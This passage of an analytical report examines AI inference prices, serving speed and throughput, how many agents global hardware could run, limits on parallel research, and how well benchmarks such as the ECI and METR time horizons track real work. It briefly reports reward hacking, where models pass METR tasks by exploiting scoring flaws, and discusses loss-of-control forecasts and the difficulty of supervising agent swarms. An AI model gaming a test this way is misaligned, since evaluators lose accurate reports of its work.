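| 10-fold | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| 13-fold | $3,850 | $296 | $23 |
| 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | $1,300 | $140 | $30 |

The rate of decline affects when the job will cost $100 less than one might expect. It takes about two years and five months if the cost falls 13-fold a year, and about three years and ten months if it falls 5-fold a year, so a forecast that used the wrong rate would be off by about 17 months.

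CatalystNeuro reports that the cost of reaching one score on the Artificial Analysis index fell 56-fold in under six months. At 13-fold a year, that fall would have taken about 19 months. This example covers only one level of performance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that new abilities stay expensive.

Ord also has a good example to support his view. After he pointed out how expensive o3 was on the ARC-AGI puzzles, many people told him the price would soon come down. When Ord (2025) checked in April 2025, the estimated cost of the cheaper setting had risen tenfold, from $20 to $200 per task. He presumed that the $3,000 setting had likewise become $30,000. The increase came from a corrected estimate rather than a higher price, but it shows how uncertain the starting point can be.

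Denain is right that no particular ability stays expensive for long, but Ord is also right that the need for more inference slows progress for people who can't keep raising their budgets. Suppose record performance costs $1 today, the cost of setting a new record rises tenfold each year, and any given level of performance then becomes ten times cheaper each year. Next year's record will cost $10 and take another year to fall to $1. The following year's record will cost $100 and take another two years. Someone with a fixed budget of $1 will therefore keep getting better models, but at half the speed of the record. With the full ranges that Gundlach and colleagues report, that person would advance between about a third and two thirds as fast as the record.

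Denain gives reasons why prices might fall more slowly in future. There is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well its developers train it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, a cheap model with the same score as an expensive one may not fully replace it.

### Subsidised prices

One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies lose money, so the falling prices may partly reflect subsidies from investors. The reader argued that DNA sequencing and batteries never had subsidies on this scale.

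A steady subsidy wouldn't affect the trend. If customers always pay half of what it costs to serve them, the price falls exactly as fast as the cost. A subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only while it keeps getting deeper, and that soon becomes impossible. A company that started by covering its costs and then cut its prices 13-fold a year without reducing those costs would recover 8% of them after one year and 0.6% after two. A one-off change is more believable. If a company went from charging twice its costs to charging half of them, that would account for a fourfold fall in price. If its prices fell 169-fold over two years, its costs would still have fallen 6.5-fold a year.

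The prices of open-weight models are the best available check on whether falling prices reflect falling costs, because the companies that host these models didn't develop them and have less reason to sell at a loss. Those prices fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Roytburg describes a brutal price war among Chinese AI companies, several of which publish their models' parameters, so the check isn't perfect. But it suggests that subsidies and shrinking margins made prices fall faster, and that most of the fall would have happened without them.

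Roytburg also reports what American businesses pay, using data from the corporate spending platform Ramp. The average price per million tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Ramp's chief economist attributes this partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing cheaper models, so the drop doesn't measure the change in cost at fixed performance. It does show that the companies are under strong pressure to cut prices. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI may be selling Luna below cost, or the model may be very efficient, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing OpenAI's costs.

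If investors lose patience, some prices could rise. The increase would be a one-off, and it wouldn't affect people who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

### Retries, checking and sign-off

Another reader argued that the cost of a benchmark answer leaves out most of the cost of finished work. A business also pays for failed attempts, software to manage the model and a person to approve the result. The reader called the total "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

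*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) accounts for failed attempts by calculating the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If each attempt has the same chance of success, this is the cost of an attempt divided by that chance, so a $2 attempt that succeeds a quarter of the time costs $8 per correct answer. The paper also compares models with a human expert's fee, so an AI lowers the overall cost only once it is cheaper than the expert. Gundlach and colleagues cite the paper's results as yearly falls in cost of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one. Retries alone therefore don't stop the cost of a correct answer from falling, because each retry also gets cheaper.

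Human checking takes a person's time, which doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. Suppose an attempt initially costs $10 and someone has to check every result, including failures. The table shows the cost per success before and after the price of an attempt falls 13-fold.

| How the result is checked | Chance of success | At $10 per attempt | At 77 cents per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software, for 1 cent | 50% | $20 | $1.56 |
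| By a person, for $50 | 50% | $120 | $102 |
| By a person, for $50 | 90% | $67 | $56 |

When software checks the result, the buyer's cost falls almost 13-fold, nearly as much as the model's price. When a person checks it, the buyer saves only 15%, and raising the model's success rate from 50% to 90% is worth far more than making the model 13 times cheaper. The objection is therefore right about supervised work but much weaker where software can do the checking.

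Much of the work done by language models still needs supervision. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Longport's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch New Metric* reports that OpenAI's Friar warned customers in July that cheap tokens may require more attempts or more human review. Her warning is sound, though she has an interest in selling expensive models. She told investors in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work, so OpenAI would bear the cost of failed attempts.

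Many of the uses that worry forecasters need little or no human checking, because hacking and much of the coding in AI research have clear tests of success. A fraudster also has little reason to pay someone to approve each message, since a message that fools nobody costs almost nothing. For these uses, the price per success can fall nearly as fast as the price per attempt. By contrast, a law firm that has to read every filing may save very little.

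## How fast models run and how many copies can run at once

Companies keep the price per token low partly by running many copies of a model on the same hardware, but sharing the hardware slows each copy down. Forecasts of a large, fast AI workforce therefore depend on how much speed a developer gives up to run more copies, and on how much the extra copies help with a given job.

### Why a single copy is slow

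A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes much longer than the calculation. For example, a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, reads about 2,039 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 29 times a second and produce at most 29 tokens per second for one user. It could do the calculations for about 2,200 tokens per second, so its calculating units would be idle almost 99% of the time.

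Serving many users together uses that idle capacity. The chip reads each block of parameters once and uses it to compute the next token for every user. Companies get the highest throughput from a chip this way, according to a Tom's Hardware article on the InferenceMax benchmark. The "copies" in these forecasts are therefore mostly separate sessions that share one set of parameters.

Each extra user still slows the others a little, because the chip also has to read that user's working memory, a record of the text so far that grows with the text. The table shows the effect for an imaginary chip that costs $4 an hour and reads 8,000 gigabytes per second. The model takes up 70 gigabytes, and each user's working memory takes up 1 gigabyte.

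| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 113 | $9.86 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | $1.11 |
| 70 | 57 | 4,000 | $0.28 |
| 200 | 30 | 5,900 | $0.19 |

Serving 200 users at once instead of one makes each token about 50 times cheaper but each user's session about four times slower. The first few added users barely slow the others down. The slowdown is worse for mixture-of-experts models, because different users' tokens go to different blocks of the model and the chip has to read most of the blocks.

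### Trading throughput for speed

A developer can also speed up a single copy by splitting the model among many chips, so that each has only a small part to read. According to Steinhardt's 2023 forecast, hardware that runs k³ ordinary copies can instead run one copy k² times as fast, which reduces total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast would replace 125 ordinary copies, and total output would fall to a fifth.

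The next table applies the rule to copies that start at five times human speed, Steinhardt's median for 2030.

| k | Speed of each copy | Copies left from every 1,000 | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times human | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 times | 125 | 50% |
| 3 | 45 times | 37 | 33% |
| 5 | 125 times | 8 | 20% |

Steinhardt misapplied the rule in one place. He wrote that an organisation with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed could instead run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, doing 360,000 years of work in three days. By his rule, it could run only 14,400 copies at that speed.

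The rule comes from how far a developer can divide the calculation. The main operation in GPT-3 is multiplication by a matrix of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers. An A100 chip can work efficiently on a block as small as 1,024 by 1,024, so the matrix can be split across 576 chips. That is 72 times as many chips as in a standard eight-chip machine, but Steinhardt expected a speedup closer to 30 times because the chips have to keep exchanging results. He thought the rule would hold until speed had increased at least a hundredfold.

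Newer chips may make it harder to speed up a copy by splitting its work among many chips. A chip that calculates faster needs a larger block of work to be fully used, which leaves fewer blocks to divide among chips. Steinhardt's measure of how fast a copy could run with as much splitting as is efficient was about a twelfth as high for Nvidia's 2022 H100 as for the best A100.

### Output speeds in 2023 and 2026

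In April 2023, GPT-4 produced about 8 tokens per second. AgentPerf, an infrastructure benchmark from 2026, gives an idea of the speeds customers now expect. According to NVIDIA, it measures how many agents a system can run while giving each one 20 or 60 tokens per second. These service targets are for one large open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so they are only a rough guide to the speed of the best closed models.

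| Model, test or forecast | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 12 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5, April 2023 | 27 | 3.3 |
| AgentPerf, slower target, 2026 | 20 | 2.4 |
| AgentPerf, faster target, 2026 | 60 | 7.2 |
| Steinhardt's median for 2030 | 42 | 5 |

The evidence for rising speed is much weaker than the evidence for falling cost. On the figures above, speed has risen between 2.4- and 7-fold in about three years, while a price that falls 13-fold a year would fall about 2,200-fold over the same period. Speed also varies so much between models that the trend can disappear depending on which model is the starting point. GPT-3.5 was already faster in 2023 than AgentPerf's slower target.

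There are two likely reasons for this. First, memory speed has improved less than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H100 is 16 times faster at arithmetic than its V100 of 2017, partly because it uses less precise numbers, but only 3.4 times faster at reading memory. Second, developers have used better hardware to run bigger models. Amodei wrote in 2024 that larger models had slowed output, better chips had sped it up, and the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

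Speed at fixed performance has probably risen faster, because small models can now match the large ones of a few years ago. In Steinhardt's tests on one family of models, a model with a tenth of the parameters ran about four times as fast. Longer reasoning can cancel out the gain in speed for the person waiting. A 20,000-token answer at 60 tokens per second takes about five and a half minutes, compared with about four minutes for a 2,000-token answer at 8 tokens per second.

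Some forecasts of loss of control assume much higher speeds. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading company to be able to run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, each producing 500 words per second, on 6% of its compute. That is 50 times human thinking speed by the forecast's estimate, or about 80 times on Steinhardt's baseline. It is also 667 tokens per second, 11 times AgentPerf's faster target. A developer could reach this speed without waiting for much faster chips. If Steinhardt's rule still holds, an 11-fold increase in speed would reduce throughput by about 70%, and the forecast also assumes chips specialised for inference.

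How much faster models are than people in real work depends on the tools they use. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that AI agents can write code and documents 10 to 100 times faster than people, but are no faster with ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 72.7% of the time, about the same as people. But agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and each step takes longer as the task goes on. Agents also have to wait for programs to load, as people do.

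### How many agents the hardware could run

Throughput has a much clearer trend than speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the number of agents the world's AI chips could serve grew 4.6-fold, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure uses an index that, according to Epoch AI, also counts memory and communication between chips. Both matter a great deal for inference, as the 70-billion-parameter example shows. If both growth rates lasted two years, computing power would grow about 7-fold and the number of agents it could serve about 21-fold.

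The number of agents a chip can run at once can rise sharply from one hardware generation to the next. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that on AgentPerf, each chip in a GB300 system ran 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. The number of agents per megawatt rose about 24-fold. The comparison somewhat favors the GB300 system, because the model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is very large and the system links 72 chips closely enough to share it.

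In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on all the AI hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert these shipments into GB300-equivalent chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run.

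According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, between 33 and 171 million agents using frontier models can run at once. An agent can run 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent can work as many hours as 4.2 employees. Together, the agents can work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

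With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents, which together would work as many hours as 8 billion people. If Li and Bye used the AgentPerf result of 57.5 agents per chip, they assumed about 33 million chips, each of which would run only one to five frontier agents. The choice of model changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 58, more than several years of growth in chip production would.

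These are estimates of capacity, and the number of agents at work will be lower. Delays in building data centres could leave some chips idle, and developers will use others for training and experiments. The copies would also have many owners. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, so in scenarios where a single company's copies act together, they would probably be only part of the total.

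It is also unclear whether customers would pay for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that serving paying customers with only a fifth of the compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if they kept growing fivefold a year. One reader objected that "current prices" is a big assumption when prices halve every quarter. At lower prices, the same revenue would pay for many more agents, so the objection makes the revenue figure less plausible but not the number of agents. For now, a shortage of capacity looks like the more immediate problem, as Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

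### Hours, tokens and finished work

A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. That estimate covers one company's existing hardware, while the later one covers three years of worldwide hardware production, so the 20- to 100-fold difference between them does not measure a year's growth.

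They also differ in how they count workers. The 2025 estimate starts from GPT-5's output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do a programming task that takes a person an hour. On that basis, its daily output equaled the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get 7 million.

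Applying the 2025 methods to the 2026 population shows how much the results depend on the method. The table assumes each agent continuously produces 20 tokens per second.

| What the comparison counts | Workers per agent | Workers for 33 to 171 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 4.2 | 140 to 720 million |
| Tokens, at human thinking speed | 10 | 330 million to 1.7 billion |
| Tokens, at GPT-5's rate on programming tasks | 0.3 to 3 | 10 to 520 million |

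The last row is the most relevant for forecasting what agents could achieve, because it is the only one based on completed work. It is still a generous estimate, since it assumes that the agents can do the job at all. Even its low end is about 1,000 times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI thought the frontier AI companies employed in 2025. The agents could therefore vastly outnumber AI researchers even if there were few of them compared with the world's workforce.

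### Work that has to happen in order

Running more copies of a model speeds up a job only if the job can be divided among them. Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan applied to the share of research that AI speeds up, also limits what extra copies can do. If a fraction f of a job must happen in sequence and N copies share the rest equally, the job runs 1/(f + (1 − f)/N) times faster than with one copy. For example, if a job takes one copy ten hours and a tenth of it is sequential, more copies can shrink the other nine hours to almost nothing, but the sequential hour remains, so the job can't run more than ten times faster.

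| Share that must happen in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 99 times | 100 times |

Serial speed has no such limit, because a faster copy also gets through the sequential part sooner. It can therefore be worth giving up a lot of throughput for speed. Steinhardt's rule implies that the same hardware can run either 125 ordinary copies or one copy that is 25 times faster. On a job that is 10% sequential, the 125 copies are about 9 times as fast as one ordinary copy, while the single fast copy is 25 times as fast. The fast copy finishes first whenever more than about 3% of the job is sequential.

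Real projects rarely divide into one sequential part and one that splits perfectly. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) instead models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. If a project has 100 one-hour steps and the longest chain of dependent steps is 20, it will take at least 20 hours however many agents work on it. In Chai's simulations, a new agent is sent to a waiting step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps that are ready. Chai scores the outcome either by the share of steps finished, which matters to a company checking all its software for flaws, or by the single best result found, which matters to a researcher looking for a better way to train a model.

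### Whether research can absorb millions of workers

The feedback argument for loss of control assumes that a growing population of AI researchers will keep making research faster. Some models of this feedback, such as Davidson and Houlden's, account for duplicated work, but in them each doubling of the workforce still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce gets.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers does not speed up research proportionally. A second identical factory doubles the output of robots, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Even if every engineer alive joined a robot factory today, the factory would not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because the engineers would still need several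 rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools raise the ceiling. A good simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes in parallel. The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion are unaffected.
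- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Two things limit how much running many fast copies of a model can speed up AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Second, a million researchers need a million useful tasks and a way to learn from each other's results. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately, but they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum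 mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This is a theoretical argument, and Trammell doesn't estimate how high the ceiling is or how fast it is rising. He says researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when the extra agents start to repeat each other's work. Better AI could also speed up research without more copies, for instance if each copy became better at choosing experiments.

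Ramez Naam thinks there is already enough evidence to expect a low ceiling on the gains from adding more agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he concludes from experiments with groups of agents that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to help the group solve harder ones. As agents are added, gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains than these results suggest, both for 100 agents and for a billion.

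Naam also reports that token use per OpenAI researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, each doubling of tokens raised the number of experiments by about 7%. That is a very small gain, but it may be due more to limited chips than to the agents, because experiments need computing time beyond what is used to generate tokens. The agents may also have made each experiment better or more ambitious, which a count of experiments doesn't measure.

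The weakest part of Naam's case is his extrapolation to a billion agents, ten million times as many as in the 100-agent comparison. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. His distinction between speed and difficulty is more useful than the exact curve. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, adds that whether swarms help may not matter much if the underlying models keep improving as steadily as they have.

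### The Navier–Stokes run

The best-known success of a large group of agents is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or roughly 100 agent-years. If each agent generated 20 to 60 tokens per second, at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the output would have cost about $0.6 to $1.9 million, roughly the size of the $1 million prize for solving the problem.

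The result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Naam's view, because the swarm solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. But the total of 100 agent-years doesn't show how much it helped to run so many agents. If all that work was necessary, the sequential part took at most 88 of the 880,000 agent-hours, or 0.01%, and research can be far more divisible than Naam and Trammell suggest. If 99% of the agents were repeating each other's work or following dead ends that others had already ruled out, 100 well-organised agents could have solved the problem in the same time. To find out which is true, OpenAI would have to give the problem to smaller groups of the same model.

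If OpenAI's agents found the method themselves, they made the kind of conceptual advance that Naam doubts many copies can provide. If they started with an idea from Buckmaster, as he alleges and OpenAI denies, they mostly did the long technical work of turning it into a proof. A proof is also unusually easy to divide among agents, because a computer can check each part before others build on it. Few research problems outside mathematics have this advantage.

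Even if larger teams add little, the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate could run between 3,300 and 17,000 teams of this size at once, each working on a different problem. That may be enough for misuse, because breaking into 10,000 unrelated companies is 10,000 separate jobs, and the attackers' agents hardly need to coordinate. Limits on parallel work are therefore a much better reason to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion than to doubt the risk of large-scale hacking.

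People can't supervise such numbers closely. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that governments should outlaw large swarms. Supervising 33 to 171 million agents around the clock, with one person on shift for every ten agents, would take 14 to 72 million full-time supervisors.

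## Whether higher scores mean better work

Every estimate of how many agents the world's chips could run depends on the agents being able to do the job. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capability. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that the model had failed to meet the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. Both results can be right, because scoring well on a test and producing usable work require different things.

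### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, since old tests become too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates one ability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The method comes from school testing, where statisticians have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that:

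expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. Fitting C, D and a to all the known scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

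Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, which GPT-6 Astra held. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024. A trend of 14 points a year from there reaches about 167 in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead. Stewart warns that this is just one data point.

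Small gaps on the index mean little. The 90% interval for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to five or six months of progress at the usual rate. Scores also change after a model's release. Lee put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by October its score was 169. Since November, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian version of the index that gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although both scored 169 in October.

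A single overall score also doesn't show differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The index can't be more reliable than the tests that go into it. In October, Epoch AI graded four benchmarks and found three flawed. It lacked the information to judge another four. Most benchmarks also cover narrow tasks, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, so the index can keep rising without any improvement in open-ended work.

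### How quickly benchmarks wear out

The formula above shows why a benchmark is useful for such a short time. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.15, a model with an ability of 146 scores 11%, one at 160 scores 50%, and one at 174 scores 89%. If the best models gain 14 points of ability a year, they go from 11% to 89% in two years. Before those two years the benchmark seems impossible, and after them good models all score so high that their results hardly differ.

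Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, approached the maximum even faster. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, when the tier was new. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to a report in the newsletter Latent Space on the day of the model's release. On the imaginary benchmark, that rise would have taken about three years instead of 14 months. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench. These are large gains in ability, but later models can improve on these scores by at most a few points, so measuring further progress requires harder tests.

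How close AI seems to human ability also depends on the difficulty a tester chooses. Stewart describes an Epoch AI test based on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic setting. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models could have learned a lot about it from their training data. To check, the researchers also tested models on the sequel, released in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and Astra won 35% of games there, compared with about 95% for top players. The models are therefore not relying on memory alone, but top players still win far more often at the hardest settings.

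### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons have no maximum, so they can keep rising as long as the testers can find longer tasks. METR hires people to do most of its tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

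An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is the same S-shape as in the ECI formula, to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is found at 80%. In a simple case, the odds of success might equal four hours divided by the length of the task:

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
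|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 36 hours | 1 to 9 | 10% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, but someone who needs 99% reliability could trust it only with jobs of about two minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate.

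The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, and a model may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have helped only with that last group.

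### The doubling time and its critics

METR's latest update, from November 2026, estimates that the best models have a time horizon of about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates of the doubling time varied a good deal with the period and the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with 228.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
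|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Most of the difference between the second and third rows comes from the change of tasks, although the two versions also cover slightly different models. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks are better but acknowledges that they measure something slightly different.

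The data are weakest for long tasks, which now matter most. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. The newest tasks are longer still, and paying several experts to spend a week on each would be very expensive. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their report's title that the models' abilities "are getting harder to measure".

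METR fits its curve on the assumption that every tenfold increase in a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the data for 26 models. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both count as tenfold progress.

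So some of the early growth was easier than it appeared, because the best horizon crossed that range between GPT-4 (under 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes). This doesn't explain the later growth, which was all above the easy range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months, which is almost the same as the latest figure.

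A model can also pass an automatic test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR has people check suspicious runs and correct the scores, so cheating inflates the published horizons only when reviewers miss it.

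METR itself makes the most serious criticism. Its standard tasks come with clear instructions, need no background knowledge and have results that software can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when a person judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also points out that a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. A one-week horizon therefore refers to a well-defined task that would take a capable person new to the project a week.

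### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, measures whether an AI agent can complete an entire paid job. It has 240 real projects from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and video production. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work worth over $140,000, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

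At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. A commenter on an Epoch AI post wrote that 46% of the early failures fell below a professional standard and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. The best score was still under 5% in mid-2026, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* concluded that it had "barely moved". In November 2026, however, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

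This result is the best evidence that rising scores reflect useful ability, because people compared finished work with work that clients had paid for. However, nearly three fifths of the projects fell below that standard.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. Each model got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

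*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that graders judged the models' work against the same list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because an editor would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks, and open-weight models struggled with both.

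*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, including the ECI's two leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The finding that no model met the standard is a little less damning than it sounds, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps doing this, its trials will always consist of work that AI can't yet do reliably, and the finding will remain true until almost no tasks are left. The number of tasks Epoch AI has handed over to models would be a better measure of progress.

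The trial is also small and covers one unusual employer. Other users have been much more impressed. After using more than 20 billion tokens on practical work, Latent Space's writers described Astra as one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. But they mostly build software, which is also the work Epoch AI found the models did best.

### How small errors add up

Long jobs fail more often than short ones partly because they offer more chances to make a mistake. If a job has n steps, each with a chance p of going right, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of success is p^n. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time.

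| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
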